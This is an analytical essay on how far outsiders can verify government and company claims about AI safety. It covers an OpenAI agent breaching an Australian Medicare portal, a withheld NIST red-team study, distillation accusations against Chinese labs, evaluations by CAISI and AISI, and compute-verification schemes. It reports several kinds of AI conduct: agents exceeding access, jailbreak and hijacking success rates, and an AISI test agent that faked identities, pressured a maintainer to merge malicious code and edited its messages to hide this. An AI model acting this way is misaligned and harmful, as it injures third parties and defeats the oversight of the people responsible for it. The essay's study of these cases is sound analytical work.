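The best-documented case is from Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending bypassed the blocks on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what officials knew and when.

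OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox only once a day and found the message the following afternoon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

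The public learned of the breach about thirteen days after the government received the email and eight days after officials confirmed the flaw. On 18 September one of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to publish. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, later texted the minister's office that he would seek an agreement that the company "will not put anything in public domain" without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister that day called the breach "low impact" and flagged it as sensitive because of media coverage of AI security.

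It is proven that the government delayed announcing the breach and that an official wanted a say in the timing, but the claim that anyone meant to hide it permanently is unsupported. Officials had good reason to check the flaw before announcing it, and analysts were still searching the logs for further damage, although an announcement was less likely to help other attackers once the portal was offline. One adviser also wanted the AI Safety Institute briefed soon "as we will get asked when they were advised", so that adviser was probably not planning to keep the breach secret for good.

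OpenAI took longer than the government. It waited about four weeks to report the intrusion after recording it, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, which did not appear to include this incident. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's rules put cases affecting outsiders on a slower track for security reasons, which would explain the omission.

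### An American study that never came out

The leading American case is a completed report on AI test results that the government never published. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave. The exercise was part of a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's Llama model, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

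According to The Decoder, unnamed sources told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the decision may have begun with Biden officials guessing what their successors would dislike. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. One participant suspected that the report was withheld because of hostility to work on diversity, and another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

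The organisers later described the exercise publicly in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They give its dates and say that four companies submitted systems for testing. They recruited the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier NIST exercise with 457 participants, and used NIST's list of risks. But they describe their partner only as an "undisclosed" part of the US government, and they do not say how many weaknesses the testers found.

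The exercise is proven to have taken place. Several unnamed sources say that officials withheld a finished report, and neither agency has denied this in the published accounts. The motive is disputed. Even on the worst reading, this was denial rather than lying, since nobody has pointed to a false statement about the results. Company representatives attended, so the firms whose systems failed could have learned about the flaws, but other developers and the public could not. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing, which makes it harder to see a good reason for keeping the earlier results private.

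### Copied models and Beijing's denials

American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers everywhere use the technique, and the accusation isn't directly about safety. But Beijing has officially denied it several times, so it is a useful test of how far such denials can be believed. Two of the accused companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, also signed the Seoul safety commitments.

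According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that their models had been copied, and Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese laboratories. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract American AI capabilities (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*).

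In September, American security agencies extended the charge to the Chinese state. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accuse these firms of extracting, since at least late 2024, billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also allege that the firms used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxy services, to get around geographic restrictions and safeguards.

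China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said American firms had distilled Chinese models too, and it threatened countermeasures. In the longer version in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also criticised American companies for "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms. These are objections to the rules and don't establish whether the six firms broke them. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'*. Four of the accused firms did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

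Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts that they were open to acting where copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments, according to an American official quoted in a Reuters investigation (carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, which show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model. This proves that Chinese researchers have trained AI on the output of American models. They published the fact, but Mao left it out when talking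 about self-reliance.

Whether there were large campaigns through fraudulent accounts is disputed. The accusers have the account records and give specific figures, but they also stand to gain from the charge. In the week of the advisory, Bessent argued that China could "never get ahead" in AI because it copied American models, and the same charge helps to justify tighter export controls. No public evidence supports the claim that the Chinese government knew. In the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the advisory provided no evidence. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, but outsiders can't count it as evidence. Beijing supports distillation, so officials probably knew about the technique, but that doesn't show they knew about the fake accounts.

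If the American accusation were entirely true, Beijing would have falsely denied commercial misconduct by its companies. That would make its other denials less believable, but it would not show that China had lied about testing its models or keeping them under control.

### Rules that keep incidents quiet

Some governments restrict by law who may be told about software flaws. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, companies that make network products must report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. People who discover a flaw generally may not publish the details before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the business's staff had reported a serious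 flaw in the widely used Log4j software to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, but had not promptly told the ministry.

These rules matter more now that AI models find software flaws. A Chinese laboratory whose model discovered a dangerous flaw in an American product would be allowed to warn the manufacturer but not Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials wrote the rules for ordinary software, so it is less clear whether they cover a weakness in an AI model, such as a tendency to evade its operators.

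Other countries restrict information too. Security researchers in most countries delay publishing a flaw until a fix is ready, and American agencies can keep some flaws secret for use in espionage. California's public-records law exempts the incident reports that large AI developers must file with the state. The state plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, so Californians may learn that accidents happened without learning which company was responsible.

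Such rules exist and limit what outsiders hear, but the claim that Beijing, or anyone else, has used them to hide an AI accident is unsupported. The Chinese rules do give the ministry early knowledge of many flaws and a legal means of keeping them from foreigners, and an honest government could want both.

### Why there is no proven lie

None of these cases shows a government knowingly misstating its own AI safety practice. Proof would probably require something like an internal memo, written before a minister announced that a laboratory's tests had taken place, recording that the laboratory had skipped them. The Australian emails are the right kind of evidence, but they show officials trying to control when a true story came out.

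Proof that states conceal or lie about AI safety is hard to get, partly because governments can have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping dangerous details from attackers. Intelligence agencies also protect their sources, so a government that has caught another lying may prefer not to explain how it knows.

Officials may also know less than outsiders assume. The Australian government said nothing about the Medicare breach for almost three months because nobody had told it. OpenAI was also unaware of the intrusion for much of that time, and found it in a retrospective review of billions of runs. If a minister had said in July that no AI agent had broken into a government system, the statement would have been false but not a lie.

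A government can also repeat a company's false claim in good faith. If Alibaba had assured the Ministry of Commerce that it used no fraudulent accounts, the ministry might have believed it. Governments have little incentive to question such assurances when the company is a national champion and the accuser is a rival. Repeating the claim without questioning it may be negligent, but calling it a lie requires evidence that an official knew it was false.

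Finally, evidence surfaces faster in some countries than in others. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a defector exposed it, more than fourteen years after the ban took effect. Australia's emails came out in about two months because a senator could demand them. A simple count of proven cases would therefore make Australia look more secretive than China, mostly because Australia's secrets are easier to find.

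### Does the lack of proof mean anything?

A lack of proof that a government is lying does not rule out a cover-up, because good concealment would leave no proof, and the deceptions that historians study are the ones that eventually failed. But if both leaked documents and their absence counted as evidence of a cover-up, no government could ever clear itself.

The absence of leaks is only weak evidence that a closed government has nothing to hide, but it is stronger evidence for an open one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a government is hiding a serious AI accident, and two years pass without a leak. If a government hiding an accident would have a 90% chance of keeping it secret that long, the analyst should lower the estimate from 50% to about 47%. If a free press and a noisy opposition reduced that chance to 40%, the estimate should fall to about 29%. Silence should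 never raise the estimate, because a government with nothing to hide is at least as likely to have no leaks.

The original 50% therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the government's record, its motives or physical signs of an accident. Accusers can keep their claim testable by saying in advance what traces a hidden accident should leave, such as a service that suddenly disappears. Australia's Medicare statistics portal went offline eight days before Albanese explained why.

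## Which AI safety claims can outsiders check?

Australia's emails came out because a senator could demand them, but outsiders can test some AI safety claims without anyone's permission. Such a claim carries more information from the start, because a liar risks exposure. What an outsider needs depends on what the claim is about. The examples in this table are invented:

| Subject of the claim | Example | What an outsider needs | What an outsider can do now |
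|---|---|---|---|
| A released model | "Our model refuses to help hackers" | Access to the model | Test it |
| Procedures before release | "We tested it for three months" | Test records, or an auditor inside the company | Read what the company publishes |
| Computing use | "We are not training anything larger" | Records from chips or data centres | Make rough estimates from satellite images and public records |
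| Internal or military use | "An officer approves every strike" | Someone on the inside | Almost nothing |

### Testing models that are already public

Chinese developers' claims about their released models are often the easiest to check, because many of the models are open-weight. Most of the leading American models are closed. Outsiders can test them through the company's service, but they need the company's help to test a model without its outer filters.

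In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the weights itself instead of using the companies' online services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

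CAISI had an interest in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". The White House had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so it included American models mainly for comparison. Hartford, in *the demonization of deepseek*, attributed the jailbreaking result to DeepSeek's lower spending on safety training, and complained that CAISI had not tested older American models. These objections concern how much blame DeepSeek deserves and don't show that the figures are wrong. Because the weights are public, anyone in China can repeat the tests that use public prompts.

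A good way to judge an interested tester is to see whether it publishes results that its government won't like, and CAISI has done so. In its 2025 test, one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. By contrast, CAISI (2026) reported in May 2026 that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But the model answered sensitive biological questions more readily than American models did. It also refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests it was given, yet never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

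The V4 test also shows that a developer can give a flattering impression with true figures. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But two of CAISI's benchmarks are private to stop developers from training their models on the questions, so DeepSeek can't check the marking on them.

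Politicians have used the tests to support different messages. Lutnick cited them in 2025 as evidence that China was far behind. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, expressed alarm at a later official finding that Z.ai's newest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Chinese models had improved in the meantime, and it is reassuring that the official results reflected this.

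Results are more believable when two institutes share the work, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, did for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent this. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own earlier assessment, so a gap of a few points between two models may come from differences in how the test was set up.

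Britain is a close American ally, so agreement from a Chinese tester would be stronger evidence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already tested advanced models, and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. These testers have interests too, since the laboratory builds models and Concordia AI works with it. Their findings are most persuasive when they are unfavourable to Chinese models, just as CAISI's are when they are unfavourable to American ones.

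### When the test itself went wrong

The *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by Britain's AISI, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that American models took against real people and organisations during testing. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It had opened the agents' access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

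In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

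Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the behaviour was less widespread than the figure suggests. AISI also admits that its own choices contributed. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, and the runs had no purpose-built monitoring. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

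AISI needs permission from Anthropic and OpenAI to test unreleased configurations, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them. Its report embarrassed both companies and AISI, so it is more believable than a favourable one would have been. But AISI also benefits from public evidence that testing matters. It plans an independent review with METR. The incident is good evidence against any claim that today's leading models reliably stay within their instructions, but it provides little evidence of how often they stray in ordinary use.

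### What passing a test doesn't prove

A test can show that a model is able or willing to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that a model never would. The five other models in AISI's experiment took no recorded unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. Even if all five took such actions as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in one run out of 35, there would be about a 28% chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

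More runs would fix that problem, but they would not help with a model that hides what it would do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals a dangerous objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden objective should still think so after the model passes, since both kinds of model were equally likely to pass. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

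Many laws and policies require safety claims that independent testers can't fully check with the access they usually have. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, and compared the access needed to check each one's safety claims with the access testers usually get. The two didn't fully match in any of the seven documents they examined most closely. Singapore's testing scheme came closest because it breaks its principles down into specific tests, though even its tests can't establish whether a model deceives its testers. The ratings depended partly on judgement, particularly about how much access an independent tester should expect.

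One remedy is to train a simple detector, called a linear probe, on a model's internal activity while it answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed the model's weights and labelled example answers. Outsiders can therefore try this method on Chinese open-weight models but not on closed American ones. However, the study tested only deceptions that the researchers already knew about, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think the methods are mature enough to solve the problem alone.

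Even ordinary test results can depend on the language of the prompt and where the model runs. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive subjects, its answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI tests Chinese models on its own servers, so it may get different results from a customer using the developer's service, where extra filters may apply. A company could truthfully say that its chatbot blocks a request even if the downloaded model answers it.

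The House committees warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is equally true of American models, and if an evaluation is evidence that one country's models are safe, it can't be worthless for the other's.

### Proving that the tests took place

Outsiders can test how a finished model behaves, but this tells them very little about what its developer did before release. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, hijacking or cyber benchmarks. Z.ai may have run careful tests and kept them private, or it may have run none.

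Lawmakers could require AI developers to have a third party assess their safety work. California's SB-1047 would have done this, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB-53, relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports, so outsiders still see mostly what the company chooses to write down.

For agreements between governments, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to test a model without either side seeing the other's sensitive data. The two governments first agree on the code for the test. The developer then loads its model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only the approved code and releases only the result. Finally, the governments compare the tested model with the one the developer deploys, to check that the developer didn't submit a safer substitute.

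In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined state. They also warned that the sealed environment can't make up for a bad test, so a developer could prove that its model had passed a test that was useless.

Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who accused Washington of using safety rules as industrial policy, wants to rely on similar tools instead of political trust, and proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Each entry in such a record usually has a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Cryptography can also prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing the model's weights or data. When a model writes code, a mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether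 the code does what its author claims.

Dong draws on Cold War arms control, in which governments that distrusted each other relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. The comparison is useful because it reverses the usual diplomatic order, in which rivals build trust before they cooperate. But even a perfect record covers only the machines that someone connected to it. Dong concedes that governments would still argue about red lines and test data, that the tools are immature and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A scholar's article also does not commit Beijing to anything. If a Chinese ministry required such records and let foreigners check them, that would be much stronger evidence.

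### Accounting for computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments have something physical to count when a country claims to be holding back from a dangerous training run. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper, verification requires knowing where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to hope that verification is possible, but Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods need years of research.

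Finding the chips is the most practical step. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that nobody removes any. Future chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. A government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

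Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips are doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours of work in 30 days. The operator declares jobs totalling 6.8 million chip-hours, and inspectors check the declaration by re-running random samples on computers that both governments trust. That leaves 400,000 chip-hours unexplained. If the smallest forbidden training run needs 2 million, the data centre cannot have carried one out in that time.

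But five such data centres could have done it together. Training across several sites, known as distributed training, is one of the main reasons Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor quite small facilities. They suggest limiting the flow of data in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but it would be inefficient as part of a larger training run. Better algorithms also make limits on computing power less useful, because developers can train a dangerous model with less of it.

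Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been through peer review, combine these ideas into a fuller plan. Governments would need to confirm that declared training, models and test results are genuine, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and propose six largely independent ways of doing this, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once:

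| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the other's suppliers | Some features are common, but their use for verification needs research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
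| Power meters and similar sensors | Measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Inspectors need separate trusted computers to check samples | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
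| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Feasible for one government alone |

In theory, each layer could verify compliance by itself, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is a little more optimistic. It finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. No government is publicly known to have made such an effort. The pledges from Bletchley, Seoul and Shenzhen don't provide for any of these measures.

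Counting chips also has limits that better engineering won't remove. Baker and colleagues point out that even if governments verify perfectly that a model stayed below a threshold, they might have chosen the wrong threshold. A country can therefore follow every rule on computing power and still release a dangerous model.

### Inside laboratories and armies

Outsiders can check almost nothing about how companies use AI models internally or how armies use them. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Once a model is trained, an army can run it at a command post on far fewer chips. Even if governments built every layer, the layers would not let them confirm that a person approves each strike.

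Outsiders then have to rely on insiders to reveal what happened, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the AISI incident, for example, a software maintainer saw and rejected the malicious code, but had little chance of tracing it to a British government test because the agent was using false identities. The public knows about it because AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and the institute decided to publish. A military laboratory that had the same accident would be under no such pressure to disclose it.

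An article in Lawfare points out that it is usually obvious whether a child has brushed their teeth, whereas a nuclear-armed state may deliberately hide what it does. AI safety claims are among the harder ones to check.

### How much can a government afford to show?

Better tools would not be enough if governments refused to let anyone use them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that such refusals are the main reason arms control is so rare, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security. They found this problem in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

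If inspectors' access to an AI laboratory is scored from 0 (they see nothing) to 100 (they see everything), a rival might need a score of at least 60 to believe that the laboratory is keeping its promises. The host might accept no more than 40, because more would reveal too much about how it builds its models. No inspection would then suit both, even if the host were complying in full. A sealed testing environment might raise the host's limit by protecting the model's weights. If the limit rose to 70, any score from 60 to 70 would work.

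The trade-off between verification and secrecy is probably harsher for AI than for missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas seeing a missile doesn't let an inspector fire it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore describes the ideal system as one that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

Verification equipment creates risks of its own. A network tap in a rival's data centre could be used for spying, and Baker and colleagues warn that some devices could also be used for enforcement. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, since few governments would accept a device that let a rival shut down their computers. Testing can be dangerous too. AISI's agents attacked real people, partly because developers had given AISI models whose filters it could turn off.

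Open-weight models largely avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because the developer has already published the weights an inspector might steal. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could agree on a set of tests, each run them on the same Chinese and American open-weight models, and publish everything. Neither government would have to open a laboratory to the other's inspectors, and each would find out whether the other's testers report poor results for their own country's models.

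## How should an analyst weigh a statement, step by step?

Rival governments are unlikely to start publishing shared tests soon, so an analyst has to judge most safety statements on incomplete evidence. The following procedure needs only open sources, and it is the same for every government and company:

1. Write down the exact claim.
2. List the explanations that could lie behind it.
3. Work out what evidence each explanation predicts, and look for it.
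4. Score the statement itself.
5. Find out what the speaker did when safety was expensive.
6. Check for deception.
7. Estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and record what would change the estimate.

### Fixing the claim

An analyst can test a claim only after describing an event that would break it. "AI should remain under human control" is too vague to test, because a government could argue that almost any system complies. An invented example of a testable claim is "Developers must tell the ministry within 24 hours if a model copies itself to an outside server". If the analyst can't think of such an event, the statement is evidence of what the speaker wants to be heard saying, and the analysis can stop there.

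The analyst should also note who is making the promise, which systems it covers and when it applies. It helps to read the original text in the original language, because headlines simplify. A reported agreement between two countries sometimes rests only on one minister's recollection of a conversation.

### Letting the explanations compete

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for the next two steps. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it and described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In the chapter on ACH, he complains that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect and then check whether the evidence supports it. It often does, because much of that evidence would support other answers too.

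Heuer's method has eight steps. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence, including assumptions and expected signs that are missing. The analyst then draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and works through it one row at a time, judging how well each piece of evidence fits every hypothesis. Rows that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart are removed. The analyst then judges the hypotheses by trying to disprove them, and checks how far the result depends on a few items. Finally, the analyst reports on all the hypotheses, not just the leading one, and names future events that would change the result.

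Here is a small matrix for a government and company that promise to test every frontier model before release. All the evidence is invented:

| Evidence | Sincere and carried out | Sincere but not carried out | Written for an audience | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister signs a summit pledge | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Testers may not discuss their work | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
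| The company publishes test reports dated before each launch | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits only if the reports are false |
| The ministry asked for a testing budget and did not get one | Unclear | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| The company delayed its best model because of a test result | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear | Does not fit |

The analyst can drop the top two rows, because they fit every explanation. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. He calls evidence that separates the hypotheses "diagnostic". His example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam could say one thing and do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would count as evidence,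 because they would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate.

According to Heuer, the most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it. An analyst can easily list plenty of evidence that fits a favourite theory, but one solid fact against it may be enough to reject it. He treats the number of contrary facts as only a rough guide, since some facts matter more than others.

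Heuer also distinguishes unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. Before writing "there is no evidence that", Heuer advises, analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see such evidence if the hypothesis were true. The phrase therefore means little when applied to a laboratory that never publishes.

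### Do these techniques improve judgement?

Controlled studies of ACH are discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report the same experiment, which randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to two groups and trained one group in ACH. Both groups then judged four hypotheses from twelve pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and may have been slightly less accurate. Their probabilities were less consistent with one another, and they were less likely to use the background information about how common each possibility was. Most of them did not follow Heuer's advice to judge hypotheses only by the evidence against them.

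The experiment counts less against ACH than it seems to. About 80% of the untrained analysts arranged the evidence in a matrix anyway, so the experiment tested the training more than the matrix. The four hypotheses also had very different base rates, and Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH gives the wrong answer in such cases because it ignores base rates. Heuer thought people commonly fail to think of some explanations, but the experiment did not show whether ACH helps with this, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses.

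But other trials are no more favourable to ACH. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case to investigate. Students trained in ACH were no better at seeking evidence that might clear the suspect than students who had only read about bias, and only about a third of the trained group said they had used the matrix. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. American and British government handbooks still recommend ACH, which Dhami and colleagues find surprising given how little it has been tested.

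Mandel and colleagues did find that accuracy improved when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and when they averaged the estimates of several analysts. Three colleagues who judge a pledge separately and then average their figures will probably do better than one colleague with a detailed matrix. The matrix is still worth drawing up, because it lets a critic see which row to dispute. But the analyst should not treat its result as the answer, and should write down a starting probability so as not to forget it.

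### Scoring the statement

The matrix deals with evidence from outside the statement. The statement itself can be scored on six points, with 0 for the weakest case, 2 for the strongest and 1 for anything in between:

| Criterion | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Names only a goal, such as "safe AI" | Names systems, actions and dates |
| Cost | Costs an insincere speaker no more than a sincere one | Costs an insincere speaker much more |
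| Checkability | Outsiders can't check it | Outsiders can check it without the speaker's help |
| Ease of withdrawal | The speaker can quietly drop it | Dropping it takes a new law or another party's consent |
| Language versions | Only one version contains the claim | All versions make the same claim |
| Money and staff | None that outsiders can see | A funded body with staff who publish results |

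Cost and checkability deserve the most weight, because they affect whether a liar would have made the statement. An analyst should judge cost from the speaker's point of view. A fine that would alarm a ministry may matter little to a company with billions in revenue, and CSET warns that companies may weigh a signal's costs differently from governments.

The total score measures only how much the statement adds to what the analyst already knew. It is not the probability that the government will keep its promise, since a government can keep even a vague, unfunded promise if it already wanted to act that way.

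Governments will also learn how analysts score their statements. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a paper on how AI developers show that they mean well, asks how hard each signal is to send without doing what it implies, and what happens to a signal once people have an incentive to game it. If analysts begin to reward staffed safety institutes, governments will open more of them, some with very few staff. Analysts will then need to tighten the criterion, perhaps by counting published results instead of headcount.

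Rosenstock also points out that a signal can mislead without anyone meaning it to, and that some signals aren't intentional at all. A low score therefore means that the statement is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the speaker is lying.

### What did the speaker do when safety was expensive?

An analyst should look for occasions when safety conflicted with another goal, and see which one the speaker chose. Good examples would be a company postponing a release while a rival was ahead, a regulator blocking a national champion's profitable product, or a government laboratory publishing an embarrassing result about its own country's best model. A government that bans an application it never wanted has given very weak evidence that it takes safety seriously, because it gave up nothing.

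Such occasions may be rare, and outsiders may not hear of them. Those who do should be careful how they explain what happened. Heuer (1981) writes in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that people tend to attribute other people's behaviour to character and their own to circumstances. He had noticed that CIA analysts who studied the Soviet Union thought the Chinese acted as they did because they were Chinese, while the Russians were responding to constraints. The China analysts thought the opposite.

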